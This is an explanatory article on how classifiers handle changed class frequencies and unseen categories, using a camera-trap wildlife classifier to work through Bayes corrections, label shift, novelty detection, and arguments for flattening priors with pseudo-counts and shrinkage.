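# How often will new conditions occur at deployment, and can a learned system recognise unusual inputs?

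## What a model assumes about how often things happen

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by the animal in them or patients by diagnosis. In machine learning, developers build a classifier by fitting a statistical model to examples that people have labelled. Some categories are common in those examples and others are rare, and these proportions influence the model's later predictions. The proportions may be different once the model is in use. A hospital in another region sees the same diseases at different rates, and a camera in a forest photographs different animals in summer and in winter.

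What frequencies should a model assume for where and when people will use it? Can the system detect inputs to which its assumptions do not apply at all, such as an animal that was not in its examples?

A *condition* is a kind of situation or input a model may encounter, such as a species in a photograph. Its *training frequency* is its share of the training data, and its *deployment frequency* is its share of the inputs when the model is in use. The *prior* is the set of probabilities one assumes for the conditions before examining a particular input.

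### The wildlife camera and its four cases

Ecologists monitor animals with camera traps, which take a burst of pictures when something moves in front of them. The largest projects collect millions of images and need software to sort them. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) describes one such program, Google's SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 65 million images and sorts photographs into 2,498 categories.

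Suppose a reserve trains a classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs. Impala appear in 600 of them, servals (long-legged spotted cats) appear in 10, and the other 390 show other animals. Aardvarks live in the reserve, but none of the photographs happens to show one. The developers removed blank frames and pictures of vehicles before training, so all of the classifier's categories are animals.

The impala is the easy case because it is common and has plenty of examples. Real collections are even more skewed towards a few animals than one might guess. In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) worked with 3.7 million North American images, more than half of which show domestic cows.

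The serval is rare, but the model has some data on it. Six of the 48 animal classes in the North American collection have fewer than 20 images each. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance at individual cameras in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. Across 546 camera traps, the two most common species at each camera made up about 71% of its images on average, or roughly 4,500 images, while the two rarest had about 49 between them.

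The aardvark is a valid answer that the sample missed. If one photograph in 1,000 at the reserve shows an aardvark, a random sample of 1,000 contains none about 37% of the time, and the real chance is higher because cameras shoot in bursts. The gap can also be systematic. An Australian group had to train its own version of SpeciesNet because the original labels lacked local species such as the musky rat-kangaroo. Benchmarks tend to exclude such cases. Beery, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*, removed every image whose species appeared only in the test set, and Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, did the same with a related collection. Accuracy figures from those datasets therefore don't measure how a model handles species missing from its training data.

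The classifier at the reserve has no category for blank frames or vehicles, so both lie outside its task. Beery and colleagues report that wind in the trees and other non-animal triggers account for up to 70% of the photographs at some locations. Whether such a frame counts as outside the task depends on the categories the developers taught the classifier. According to Google, SpeciesNet has "blank" and "vehicle" categories, and in the version of iWildCam that Koh and colleagues used, "empty" is the most common label, at 34%.

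A photograph of a serval is a *rare input* because the training distribution produces it, but seldom. A photograph of a truck is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The reserve's cameras occasionally photograph aardvarks, which makes them rare inputs, but the training data contained none, so an aardvark is as new to the fitted model as a truck. Researchers usually count a class missing from the training data as OOD.

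A wildlife classifier with no category for aardvarks will label a photograph of one as some other animal, because the probabilities it outputs must add up to one over the categories it has. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* that current wildlife classifiers all work this way, and that they remain overconfident when the species is unknown to them.

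### How training frequencies enter a prediction

Developers commonly train a classifier by minimising its *log loss*, which is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the animal is a serval, a classifier that gave "serval" a probability of 0.30 has a loss of 1.7 bits. The loss would be 6.6 bits if it had given a probability of 0.01.

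Over many photographs, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual proportions. Suppose a blurred picture of a spotted flank fits a serval and a leopard equally well, and the training set has 10 servals and 40 leopards. The best available answer is then 0.2 for serval and 0.8 for leopard, based entirely on the counts.

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

p(species | photo) = p(photo | species) × p(species) ÷ p(photo)

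The first factor on the right describes how well the photograph fits the species' appearance. The second is the prior, which the classifier learns from the class frequencies in the training set as it minimises its loss. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, concluded that the classifier's probabilities are therefore not valid for real-world data with other class frequencies. Better training on the same data does not help. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the photographs to which it gives a 0.30 probability of serval, 30% are servals. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on its training distribution, needs a correction once the class frequencies change.

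Jeon and colleagues took BioCLIP 2, a large model already trained on biological images, and trained it further on the labelled pictures from each camera. Species that were absent or nearly absent from those pictures tended to receive much lower scores afterwards, even where the original model had represented them well. When they tested each model on the following period at 20 selected cameras, accuracy averaged over species fell from 75.8% before the extra training to 53.2% after it. The uneven number of pictures per species explains only part of this drop, because species frequencies and backgrounds also changed between periods.

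### Correcting for changed frequencies

If a species looks the same as before and only its frequency has changed, one can take the old prior out of the prediction and put a new one in. It is easiest in odds, where odds are p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Suppose the reserve's classifier gives a photograph a 0.30 probability of showing a serval, and that servals, which made up 1% of the training set, now make up 5% of what the cameras record.

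- The old odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429.
- The prior odds were 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101 and are now 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526, which is 5.21 times as much.
- The new odds are 0.429 × 5.21 = 2.23, and the new probability is 2.23 ÷ 3.23, or about 0.69.

The answer has changed from "probably not a serval" to "probably a serval", although the picture is the same. Dividing the old odds by the old prior odds shows that a serval is about 42 times as likely as another animal to produce this photograph. That is enough to make a serval more likely than not at a prevalence of 5%, but not at 1%.

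This two-way version lumps all other animals together and assumes that the mix among them has not changed in a way that matters for the photograph. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the full rule for many species, which does not require retraining the classifier. The rule multiplies each species' probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

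The correction's arithmetic is exact, but its inputs may be wrong. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, stress that adjusting a classifier's probabilities has no justification if they are poor approximations of the true ones, and neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the reserve's score of 0.30 should have been 0.10. The right answer at 5% prevalence would then be 0.37, but the correction would still give 0.69. The rule also can't correct the aardvark's score, because it would have to divide by the aardvark's old frequency in the sample, which is zero.

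### What wrong frequencies cost

*Entropy* measures how evenly probability is spread over the conditions. Its formula is −Σ p log p, summed over all conditions. Four equally common species have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four. If one species makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits.

Entropy is also the average log loss of someone who knows the true frequencies and must assign probabilities for the next photograph without seeing it. Anyone who assumes other frequencies has a higher average loss, and the excess is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ p log(p ÷ q), where p stands for the true frequencies and q for the assumed ones. If servals are 5% of the photographs and the model assumes 1%, the excess is 0.060 bits per photograph. If the model assumes 5% and the true figure is 1%, the excess is 0.036 bits. These averages look small because most photographs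 are not servals. On each serval photograph, the model that assumes 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits, compared with 4.3 bits had it assumed the true 5%. Had it assumed zero, its loss on the first serval would have been infinite, which is the reason for reserving some probability for conditions that the sample missed.

The training counts are partly a product of chance, so a model can *overfit*, which means it fits accidents of a finite sample and predicts new data less well as a result. If all ten serval photographs come from one camera beside a fallen log, the classifier may learn to associate servals with the log. Koh and colleagues suspect something like this in their camera-trap data. They trained models on images from 243 cameras, then tested them on earlier or later days from those cameras and on 48 new cameras. Macro F1, a score that weights all species equally, fell from 47.0 on the familiar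 cameras to 31.0 on the new ones. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, because common classes dominate it. The species mix also differed between the two test sets, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

### Kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and use. *Shift Happens* (2021) follows an earlier taxonomy that classifies shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Different papers use "label shift", "prior shift" and "prior probability shift" for the same thing.

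| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How often each species occurs | How each species looks | Servals go from 1% to 5% of photographs |
| Covariate shift | The mix of images | The right label for a given image | More of the photographs come from dusk than before |
| Conditional shift | How a species looks | How often each species occurs | Mud covers the animals' markings after rain |
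| Concept shift | What the labels mean | Possibly everything in the images | Taxonomists split one species into two |

The Bayes correction is valid only for label shift. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why with an extreme case. If all cats were labelled "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", the photographs would look the same, so no method could detect the change from them.

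Label shift assumes that the species mix changes while each species looks the same, which is only approximately true at real cameras. Jeon and colleagues measured how much the mix changed between consecutive periods, mostly of about a month. On average, about 39% of the total share moved from some species to others between periods at one camera, and 6% at another. Vegetation, light and weather also changed, so the animals' appearance did not stay the same. Correcting for label shift therefore fixes only part of the problem, and how much it helps needs to be measured at the site.

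### Where the two questions meet

Suppose the reserve adds a detector that raises an alarm when a photograph looks unlike the training data. An alarm is evidence in the same sense as the serval's score. The odds that the input is new are the odds before the alarm multiplied by how much more often the detector fires on new inputs than on ordinary ones. The prior here is the *novelty rate*, π, the share of deployment inputs that are out-of-distribution. It cannot be estimated from the training data, which by definition contain no such inputs. Because π differs between sites, the same alarm can be good evidence of a new species at a newly opened site but most likely a false alarm at a well-surveyed one.

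Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, built a test with photographs from the Serengeti. The system first receives ordinary images and then a stream in which an unknown fraction, possibly zero, is novel. It gets no signal when the second stream begins. Tematelewo notes that researchers have mostly studied changed class frequencies and new classes separately, each with its own benchmarks, although a deployed system has to handle both.

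Estimating frequencies can in turn depend on recognising unusual inputs. According to Dive into Deep Learning, methods that estimate deployment frequencies from a classifier's outputs require that the new data contain only categories the model has already seen. If the system at the reserve doesn't recognise an aardvark as new, it counts it as some other animal, perhaps a warthog. A correction based on those counts then raises the prior for warthogs, which makes the system slightly more likely to label the next aardvark a warthog too.

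## Should the assumed frequencies match the observed ones?

To correct a classifier's probabilities, developers have to assume how often each class will occur where the classifier is used, and at first they have only the counts from old photographs. Servals made up 1% of the reserve's sample. Should the reserve assume that 1% of future photographs will show a serval? Psychologists have asked the same question about human perception, and many hold that a prior works best when it matches the frequencies in the observer's surroundings. Jacob Feldman (2013) disagreed in *Tuning Your Priors to the World*, arguing that an uncertain observer should lean towards a more even prior.

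### The observer tuned to its surroundings

An *ideal observer* is a theoretical model that performs a task as well as the available information allows. According to *The Brightness of Colour*, a study of colour vision, any Bayesian ideal observer applies Bayes' rule to the possible states of the world, weighs the result by the usefulness of each answer and picks the best one. Feldman opposes the view that each state's prior in this calculation should equal its real frequency.

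People's expectations move towards the frequencies they encounter. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants judged the direction of faint clouds of moving dots. Two directions, 64° apart, came up more often than the rest. After a few minutes, participants perceived the dots' motion as closer to those two directions than it was. When they reported seeing dots on a blank screen, they tended to report the two frequent directions. Most had not noticed that any direction was more common. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) reports that when the values people had to estimate clustered around two points, their estimates were similarly pulled towards both. Expectations also seem to match the frequencies in everyday surroundings. According to *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient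 reallocation of neural coding resources*, vertical and horizontal edges outnumber slanted ones in photographs, and human vision encodes them more precisely.

These experiments are about what people do, so they can't settle what a prior should be. The expectations that participants learned from the moving dots were also only approximately right, and they varied a lot from person to person. *Are Performance Limitations in Visual Short-Term Memory Tasks Due to Capacity Limitations* (2014) argues for matching on the grounds that an organism could hardly survive if its expectations had little to do with its surroundings. That argument rules out a wildly wrong prior, but it doesn't rule out one that is somewhat more even than the true frequencies.

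### Feldman's argument

Part of the argument is philosophical. In traditional Bayesian thought, a probability is a degree of belief that depends on what a person knows, not a property of the world. Feldman points out that on this view there is no true prior for anyone's prior to match. Feldman's follow-up, *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* (2017), argues that even if true probabilities exist, no objective method can identify them, because observers who take different information into account will arrive at different estimates and no general procedure shows which is right.

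The reserve has this problem too. Suppose servals appear in 1% of all its photographs, in 4% of those taken at night, and in none of those taken on a rocky hill. All three figures are correct, but it isn't obvious which is the right prior for a photograph taken on the hill at night.

In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, Baxter (2019) argues that a prior can be a fact. He considers a learner that faces many related tasks and defines an "objective prior" as the distribution from which the tasks come. If the learner starts with a set of candidate priors that includes the true one, it can find the true one by sampling tasks. With records from several hundred reserves, one could learn how the share of servals varies between reserves and use that distribution as the prior for a new reserve. Someone would still have to decide which reserves count as similar.

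A person who regards probability as belief can still choose to believe the observed frequencies, so the philosophical point alone gives no reason to move away from them. Feldman's other point, overfitting, is a reason to do so. A prior that matches the observed frequencies exactly also reproduces the sample's chance features, so it performs worse in later encounters with the same environment. Feldman concludes that the prior should lean away from the observed frequencies and towards "simpler and more entropic" (more even) ones whenever there is uncertainty about the environment.

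### Why errors near zero are expensive

*Playing it safe* (Fleig and Balasubramanian, 2023) works out the mathematics behind a similar recommendation. It studies living organisms that have to bet on an uncertain environment, and it measures the loss from wrong beliefs by the KL divergence, which is the excess log loss introduced above.

The same error in an assumed frequency adds much more loss for a rare species than for a common one. If a species makes up 50% of the photographs and the reserve assumes 49.1%, the excess loss is 0.0002 bits per photograph. If it makes up 1% and the reserve assumes 0.1%, the error is still 0.9 percentage points, but the excess loss is 0.020 bits, about 87 times as much. Overestimating the rare species by the same amount, at 1.9%, adds only 0.004 bits. For small errors, the excess loss is roughly proportional to δ² ÷ [θ(1 − θ)], where θ is the true frequency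 and δ is the error, so a small error adds about 25 times as much loss at 1% as at 50%.

Chance easily produces errors of this kind for rare species. The standard error of an observed frequency, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(θ(1 − θ) ÷ N) for N independent photographs. It equals θ when θ = 1 ÷ (N + 1). With 1,000 photographs, that frequency is just under 0.1%, almost exactly the aardvark's. The observed frequency of such a species may well be zero, and only assuming a frequency of zero can lead to an infinite loss.

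Fleig and Balasubramanian call frequencies near 0 or 1 "complex", because a tiny change in them produces a distribution that is easy to tell apart from the old one. They call frequencies in the middle "simple". With two outcomes, the simplest distribution is 50:50, and with d outcomes, it gives each a frequency of 1/d. In their model, a bias towards simplicity is therefore a bias towards evenness.

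### Mixing the counts with a prior

Their estimate is a weighted average of a prior frequency and the observed one:

θ = κ·θ_prior + (1 − κ)·θ_observed, with κ = N0 ÷ (N0 + N)

N is the number of real observations, and N0 is the number of imaginary observations, or pseudo-counts, that the prior is worth. When N is much smaller than N0, κ is close to 1 and the prior dominates. As N grows much larger than N0, κ approaches 0 and the estimate becomes nearly equal to the observed frequency.

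Suppose the reserve's list has 20 species, including the aardvark, and the prior gives each 5%. Let N0 be 100, which amounts to five imaginary photographs of each species. The table shows the estimates if impala make up 60% of the real photographs and servals 1%. Suppose also that the cameras record no aardvarks in the two smaller samples and 100 in the largest.

| Photographs (N) | κ | Impala | Serval | Aardvark |
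|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 32.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 55.0% | 1.4% | 0.45% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 59.9% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

The formula follows from ordinary Bayesian inference. A Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over proportions that add up to one, can describe uncertainty about a set of frequencies. After it is updated on the counts, its mean is exactly this mixture, and no other estimate has a lower expected KL divergence under the updated distribution. Choosing N0, and therefore κ, is a separate problem with several competing solutions.

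Fleig and Balasubramanian held κ fixed and looked for the θ_prior that minimises the average loss over all possible random samples. When N is large, nearly every sample matches the true frequency, so the best θ_prior is the true frequency. When N is small, the samples scatter to both sides of it. For a rare species, a sample that is too low increases the loss more than one that is too high, so the best θ_prior lies above the true frequency, towards the middle. In very small samples, the scatter is wide enough that the boundary at 1 also matters, which partly cancels this effect.

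They used the true frequency in this calculation, but the reserve doesn't know it. They acknowledge that choosing the optimal prior requires knowing the truth, or at least the range of possible truths. The calculation supports leaning towards the middle when data are few, but the reserve can't use it to decide how far to lean.

### Bacteria with a short memory

To illustrate the trade-off, Fleig and Balasubramanian simulated colonies of bacteria in an environment that contains either nutrients or an antibiotic at each step. Each bacterium takes one of two forms. The growth form multiplies when there are nutrients and dies when there is antibiotic. The resistant form survives the antibiotic but doesn't multiply. A colony grows fastest in the long run if the share of bacteria in the growth form equals the probability of nutrients. Gamblers follow the same rule, called Kelly betting, when they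 divide their whole stake among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities.

Any other division slows the colony's growth by exactly the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those the division implies. Suppose the antibiotic is present 20% of the time. In a simple version of the model, the best possible growth rate is 0.28 bits per step, which is the entropy of a 50:50 environment (1 bit) minus the entropy of this one (0.72 bits). If the colony always splits itself 50:50, the KL divergence is also 0.28 bits, so the colony doesn't grow.

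Three colonies started with ten bacteria each and kept a memory of the last five states. All of them used the κ formula with a 50:50 prior, but with different values of N0: 0, 1 and 40. After five nutrient states in a row, the formula puts no bacteria in the resistant form if N0 is 0, about 8% if N0 is 1, and 44% if N0 is 40. The colonies then went through the same sequence of states, which included one antibiotic episode.

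The colony that relied on raw frequencies grew fastest until the antibiotic arrived and killed every bacterium in it. The colony with N0 = 40 lost the fewest bacteria and recovered first, but it grew slowly, and the colony with N0 = 1 eventually overtook it. The population curves are averages over 50 runs.

The simulation uses only three settings and one sequence of states chosen by the researchers, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't identify the best N0. The first colony died because its estimate was exactly zero, so the result is stronger evidence against assuming zeros than for more even estimates in general. Real *E. coli* hedge far less than the winning colony did. Fleig and Balasubramanian cite a resistant fraction between one in a million and one in 100,000. That would still leave at least a thousand survivors in a colony of a billion bacteria, but a colony of ten would probably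 have none.

### Sampling error and a changing world

The observed frequencies can be wrong because the sample was small or because the world has changed since. More data reduces only the sampling error. With 1,000 independent photographs, the standard error of the serval's 1% is 0.31 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is 0.03. If photographs come in bursts, with each visit by an animal yielding three nearly identical frames, 1,000 photographs carry about as much information as 333 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.55 points. The error still shrinks as photographs accumulate, and κ rightly shrinks with it.

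Now suppose servals go from 1% of the photographs to 5% next year. An estimate from 100,000 old photographs would be very precise but wrong by four percentage points, and another 100,000 from the same period would not reduce that error. Changes of this size are realistic, given how much the species mix shifted between periods at some of the cameras Jeon and colleagues studied.

The κ formula gives no protection here if N counts every photograph ever taken, because κ will be close to zero. If N instead counts only the last 1,000 photographs, κ never falls below 0.09. N was likewise limited for the simulated bacteria, where it was fixed at 5. Fleig and Balasubramanian also remark, but do not show, that what an organism learns in a changing world is useful only for a limited time, which makes precision less valuable and safety more important.

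Human perception also seems to give recent experience extra weight. In another experiment from *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, participants watched moving lines and at first misjudged their direction as if they expected slow movement. One group then practised with faster lines over five daily sessions. Their bias weakened, and after three days it reversed. Part of the change took place within a session, and some of it lasted until the next day. In the lecture slides *‘Bayesian’ theories of perception, cognition and mental illness*, Seriès gives the standard prediction that priors should reflect the statistics of the sensory world, then adds in brackets "on which time-scale?". The same question applies to the reserve, since last month's frequencies, last year's and those of the past decade may all differ.

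Uncertainty about how frequencies will change can favour assuming a more even distribution. Under log loss, the best single assumption is the average of the possible future frequencies, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose servals make up 1% of animals now and are as likely to become five times as common as five times as rare. Their share will then be 5% or 0.2%, which averages 2.6%, well above the present 1%. The average is higher because a rare species' share can rise by more percentage points than it can fall. More generally, the average of several distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average.

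But this depends on not knowing which way the change will go. If the reserve is about to remove a fence and expects many more impala to enter, its best forecast is less even than its present counts. Developers can also prepare by training a model for the least favourable mix of species instead of averaging.

### Where unequal costs belong

The seriousness of missing a serval is a reason to check more photographs, but it isn't evidence that servals are more common, so it doesn't justify raising their assumed frequency. Suppose that missing a serval is ten times as bad as having a ranger check a photograph for nothing. The ranger should then check every photograph with a serval probability above 1/11, or about 9%, which includes the photograph from the earlier example, with its probability of 0.30.

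The developers could get the same decision by multiplying the prior odds of a serval by ten and telling the ranger to check whenever the probability exceeds 50%. The 0.30 would become 0.81. People probably confuse the two procedures because they are equivalent for this one decision. But if an ecologist adds up the adjusted probabilities to estimate how many photographs show servals, the estimate will be far too high.

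Mixing an event's frequency with its usefulness may do no harm in animals. *Are Performance Limitations in Visual Short-Term Memory Tasks Due to Capacity Limitations* allows that an event may have a high internal probability because detecting it brings a reward or helps the animal survive, even if the event is not common. But a classifier's probabilities usually have more than one use, so the ideal observer in *The Brightness of Colour* is a better guide for classifiers. It considers the usefulness of an answer only after combining the prior with the evidence.

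### How far the argument reaches

If data are plentiful and the world is stable, flattening the assumed frequencies only makes a model less accurate. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) supports this with a model of a decision-maker that can process limited information. As that limit rises, the best prior approaches the actual distribution of states in the world. But when the decision-maker has to learn the distribution from a finite sample, Bayesian inference does better on average than using the sample's frequencies directly.

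The κ formula already allows for this, because its flattening fades as N grows. But data can be plentiful sooner than one might expect. If we treat the 1,000 photographs as independent, the raw frequency of servals is typically off by 0.31 points, and the flattened one, with N0 = 100, by 0.46, because the prior pulls it towards 5%. The impala's flattened estimate is about 5 points too low, roughly three times its sampling error. Only the aardvark's estimate clearly benefits. At 0.45% it is too high, but this adds just 0.003 bits of loss per photograph, and the raw estimate was zero. A smaller N0 would distort the common species' estimates less and still keep the aardvark's above zero.

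Whether a prior is even also depends on how the conditions are grouped. An even prior over the reserve's 20 species gives each one 5%. Suppose those species belong to 16 genera. An even prior over genera gives 6.25% to the serval, which is the only species in its genus, and 3.1% to the leopard, which shares its genus with the lion. If a blurred picture fits both cats equally well, they are equally likely under the species prior, but the serval is twice as likely under the genus prior. The aardvark is the only species in its order, so if the reserve's animals fall into five orders, an even prior over orders gives it 20%.

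A similar difficulty arises for a single species. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a study of how people judge probabilities, compares three priors that statisticians have proposed for expressing ignorance about a probability. The uniform prior amounts to adding one imaginary photograph that shows the species and one that doesn't. Jeffreys' prior adds half a photograph of each kind, and Haldane's adds practically nothing. If none of 1,000 photographs shows an aardvark, the three estimates of its frequency are 0.10%, 0.05% and zero.

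The reserve can reply that it has to use some list of categories and that its ecologists want species. That is a fair reason to report results by species, but not to assume that species are equally common. For the rarest animals, the counts are too small to override the prior, so the choice of list will affect the answer.

A simpler hypothesis doesn't always have higher entropy, either. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) contrasts priors based on symmetry or maximum entropy, which treat the alternatives as equally as the known constraints allow, with Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses. The hypothesis that every photograph shows an impala is very simple to state, but it has zero entropy, which puts it at the complex extreme of the measure that Fleig and Balasubramanian use.

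Simplicity can also mean having fewer categories. Gershman and Niv (2013), in *Perceptual estimation obeys Occam's razor*, asked people to estimate the number of coloured circles on a screen, where the typical number depended on the colour. When the ranges for the different colours overlapped a lot, people's estimates shifted towards a value between the two averages, as if they had put all the displays in one group. A developer who merges servals and leopards into "spotted cats" also simplifies the model, but this doesn't affect how evenly the probability should be divided among the remaining categories. Feldman's two adjectives lead to the same choice when the list of conditions is fixed and only their frequencies are in question, but they can lead to opposite choices about other parts of a model.

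A committed Bayesian might object that the dispute confuses a belief about the next photograph with a belief about the frequencies themselves. For example, someone might believe that the next photograph has a 1% chance of showing a serval, and also that the share of servals is probably between 0.5% and 2%. Someone who starts with a prior over the frequencies and updates it on the counts gets a probability for the next photograph that already allows for the uncertainty, and has no reason to flatten it again. The κ formula is the result of this procedure.

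This objection seems right, and it narrows the case for entropic priors. Uncertainty is a good reason to pull the observed frequencies towards a prior, but an even prior makes sense only if the reserve's staff know nothing else about its animals. If surveys of neighbouring reserves show that impala usually make up half of the photographs and aardvarks 0.2%, the estimates should lean towards those figures rather than towards 5% for each species.

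Bayesian updating doesn't eliminate overfitting, though. *Bayes is guaranteed to overfit* (2023), a statistics blog post, rejects the claim in its title as too sweeping but accepts the idea behind it. Fitting pulls predictions from the prior towards the observed data, so the error on those data tends to be smaller than the error on new data. More flattening would help if something in the calculation were wrong, such as an N that is too large because the reserve counted every frame of a burst as an independent observation, but the gap between the two errors doesn't show that it would help.

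## How far to flatten, and what entropic priors do to overfitting

A reserve that pulls its observed frequencies towards an even prior has to choose how hard to pull. In the κ formula, this means choosing N0, the number of imaginary photographs. Some statisticians fix N0 by convention, while others estimate it from the counts or tune it on held-out data.

Suppose that of 20 photographs from a new site, 17 show impala, 3 show warthogs and none show aardvarks. For simplicity, suppose also that no other species could appear there. If we used the observed frequencies of 85%, 15% and 0% as predicted probabilities, the first aardvark would give an infinite log loss, because its predicted probability was zero.

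### Adding the same number to every count

The uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior, introduced above for a single species, extend to any number of species. The uniform prior leads to Laplace's rule, which adds 1 to each count. The counts become 18, 4 and 1 out of 23, and the aardvark's estimated frequency is 4.3%. Jeffreys' prior adds ½ to each count instead, so the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 21.5, or 2.3%. In data compression, adding ½ is known as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator.

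*Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (Hausser and Strimmer, 2008) lists two more conventions. Perks' prior divides one imaginary photograph equally among the species, which gives the aardvark 1.6%. A "minimax" prior adds √N imaginary photographs in total, which gives it 6.1%. Hausser and Strimmer report no general agreement on which convention is best, and warn that a poor choice can do worse than the raw frequencies.

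Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, quotes a bound on the expected excess log loss of Laplace's rule that holds whatever the true frequencies are. For three species and 20 photographs, the bound is 0.13 bits per photograph. But this limits the average loss over possible samples, and an unlucky sample can do worse. To protect against unlucky samples, Mourtada derives a rule that flattens more. With three species and 1,000 photographs, guarding against a one-in-a-million sample would mean adding about 4.6 to each count instead of 1. The proof shows how the best amount to add grows with the desired confidence, but its constants are so large (one is 110,000) that the guarantee is useless at the reserve's sample sizes.

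### Estimating the amount from the counts

*Shrinkage* means pulling a noisy estimate towards a fixed target. The James–Stein method estimates from the data how much shrinkage would minimise the expected squared error. Hausser and Strimmer apply it to frequencies, with equal frequencies as the target:

κ = (1 − Σθ²) ÷ [(N − 1) × Σ(θ − 1/d)²]

Here θ stands for each observed frequency and d for the number of species. The weight κ is large when the sample is small or the observed frequencies are nearly even.

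- Σθ² = 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so the numerator is 0.255.
- The squared distances from one third add up to 0.412. Multiplied by 19, this gives 7.82.
- κ = 0.255 ÷ 7.82 = 0.033.

The aardvark gets a third of that weight, or 1.1%. Adding 0.22 to each count gives the same result, so James–Stein shrinkage amounts to adding a pseudo-count calculated from the data.

The formula has weaknesses for this purpose. If all 20 photographs had shown impala, the numerator would be zero and the formula would give the other two species no probability. Squared error also penalises mistakes about rare species very little, unlike log loss. If the 20 photographs came in bursts of three, N would be about seven, κ would be 0.11, and the aardvark's frequency would be 3.6%.

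Developers can also tune the pseudo-count on *held-out* data, which they did not use for the estimate. With only 20 photographs, they can leave out one at a time, estimate the frequencies from the other 19, and record the log loss on the one they left out. The average loss is 0.698 bits with no pseudo-count, 0.722 with ½ and 0.747 with 1. Developers using this procedure would therefore choose no flattening, because none of the photographs they left out showed an aardvark.

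A single photograph could reverse this. If the counts had been 17, 2 and 1, leaving out the only aardvark would have given an estimate of zero and an infinite loss with no pseudo-count, and the best pseudo-count would have been about 1.3. (Good–Turing estimation, a method for unseen species, also relies on species that appear exactly once.) Choosing one pseudo-count for many sites together is more stable. The developers should then hold out whole visits by an animal, because a frame from the same burst as a training photograph is too easy to predict.

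### When flattening helps and when it hurts

The table shows the excess log loss of each rule, in bits per photograph, for three possible sets of true frequencies. The percentages at the top are for impala, warthogs and aardvarks, in that order.

| Rule | Added to each count | Aardvark estimate | Truth 80/15/5 | Truth 84/15/1 | Truth 90/10/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 0 | 0% | infinite | infinite | 0.016 |
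| James–Stein | 0.22 | 1.1% | 0.055 | 0.0003 | 0.036 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.060 |
| Laplace | 1 | 4.3% | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.102 |

Each truth has a different best rule, and 20 photographs aren't enough to tell the three truths apart. The chance of drawing exactly 17, 3 and 0 is 9% under the first, 20% under the second and 19% under the third. In the last case no aardvarks live at the site, so every increase in flattening makes the estimate worse. The added loss is at most about 0.1 bits here, which is small compared with the infinite loss that flattening guards against. An ecologist who knows whether aardvarks live in the area could reduce the loss more than any choice among the rules would, by taking the species off the list or supplying a better prior than an even one.

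### Long lists of species

Fixed pseudo-counts cause much more trouble when there are many categories. SpeciesNet has 2,498. Suppose a reserve collects 1,000 photographs, 600 of which show impala, and then adds 1 to the count for each category. The imaginary photographs outnumber the real ones, and the impala's estimated frequency falls from 60% to 17%. If the reserve adds ½ instead, it falls to 27%. With Perks' prior it stays at 60%, but each unseen species gets a probability of less than one in a million.

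Hausser and Strimmer tested such rules in simulations with 1,000 categories and between 10 and 10,000 observations. Pseudo-counts of ½ and 1 did very well when the true frequencies were fairly even, less well when they followed a power law, and failed completely when a handful of categories had nearly all the probability. James–Stein shrinkage had small errors in all four scenarios. However, they measured squared error, so the results don't show that the James–Stein estimates for rare categories would do well under log loss.

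*Entropy and Inference, Revisited* (Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, 2001) explains why the fixed rules fail. Each rule corresponds to a Dirichlet prior, and with many categories such a prior almost fixes the entropy before any data are seen. The entropy of 1,000 frequencies is a sum of 1,000 small terms, and chance variations in the terms largely cancel, as they do in the total of 1,000 dice. Under Laplace's rule, the entropy averages 9.36 bits, out of a possible 9.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Yet if one species makes up 60% of the photographs, the entropy cannot exceed 4.96 bits, however the rest are divided. Laplace's rule therefore gives almost no prior probability to a mix of species like the reserve's.

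Other pseudo-counts move the expected entropy without making it much less certain. The standard deviation peaks at about 0.61 bits, near Perks' value of one imaginary observation in total. Until the data are plentiful, the estimated entropy mostly reflects the prior. When Nemenman and colleagues generated data with one pseudo-count and analysed them with another, the results were wrong but had very narrow error bars.

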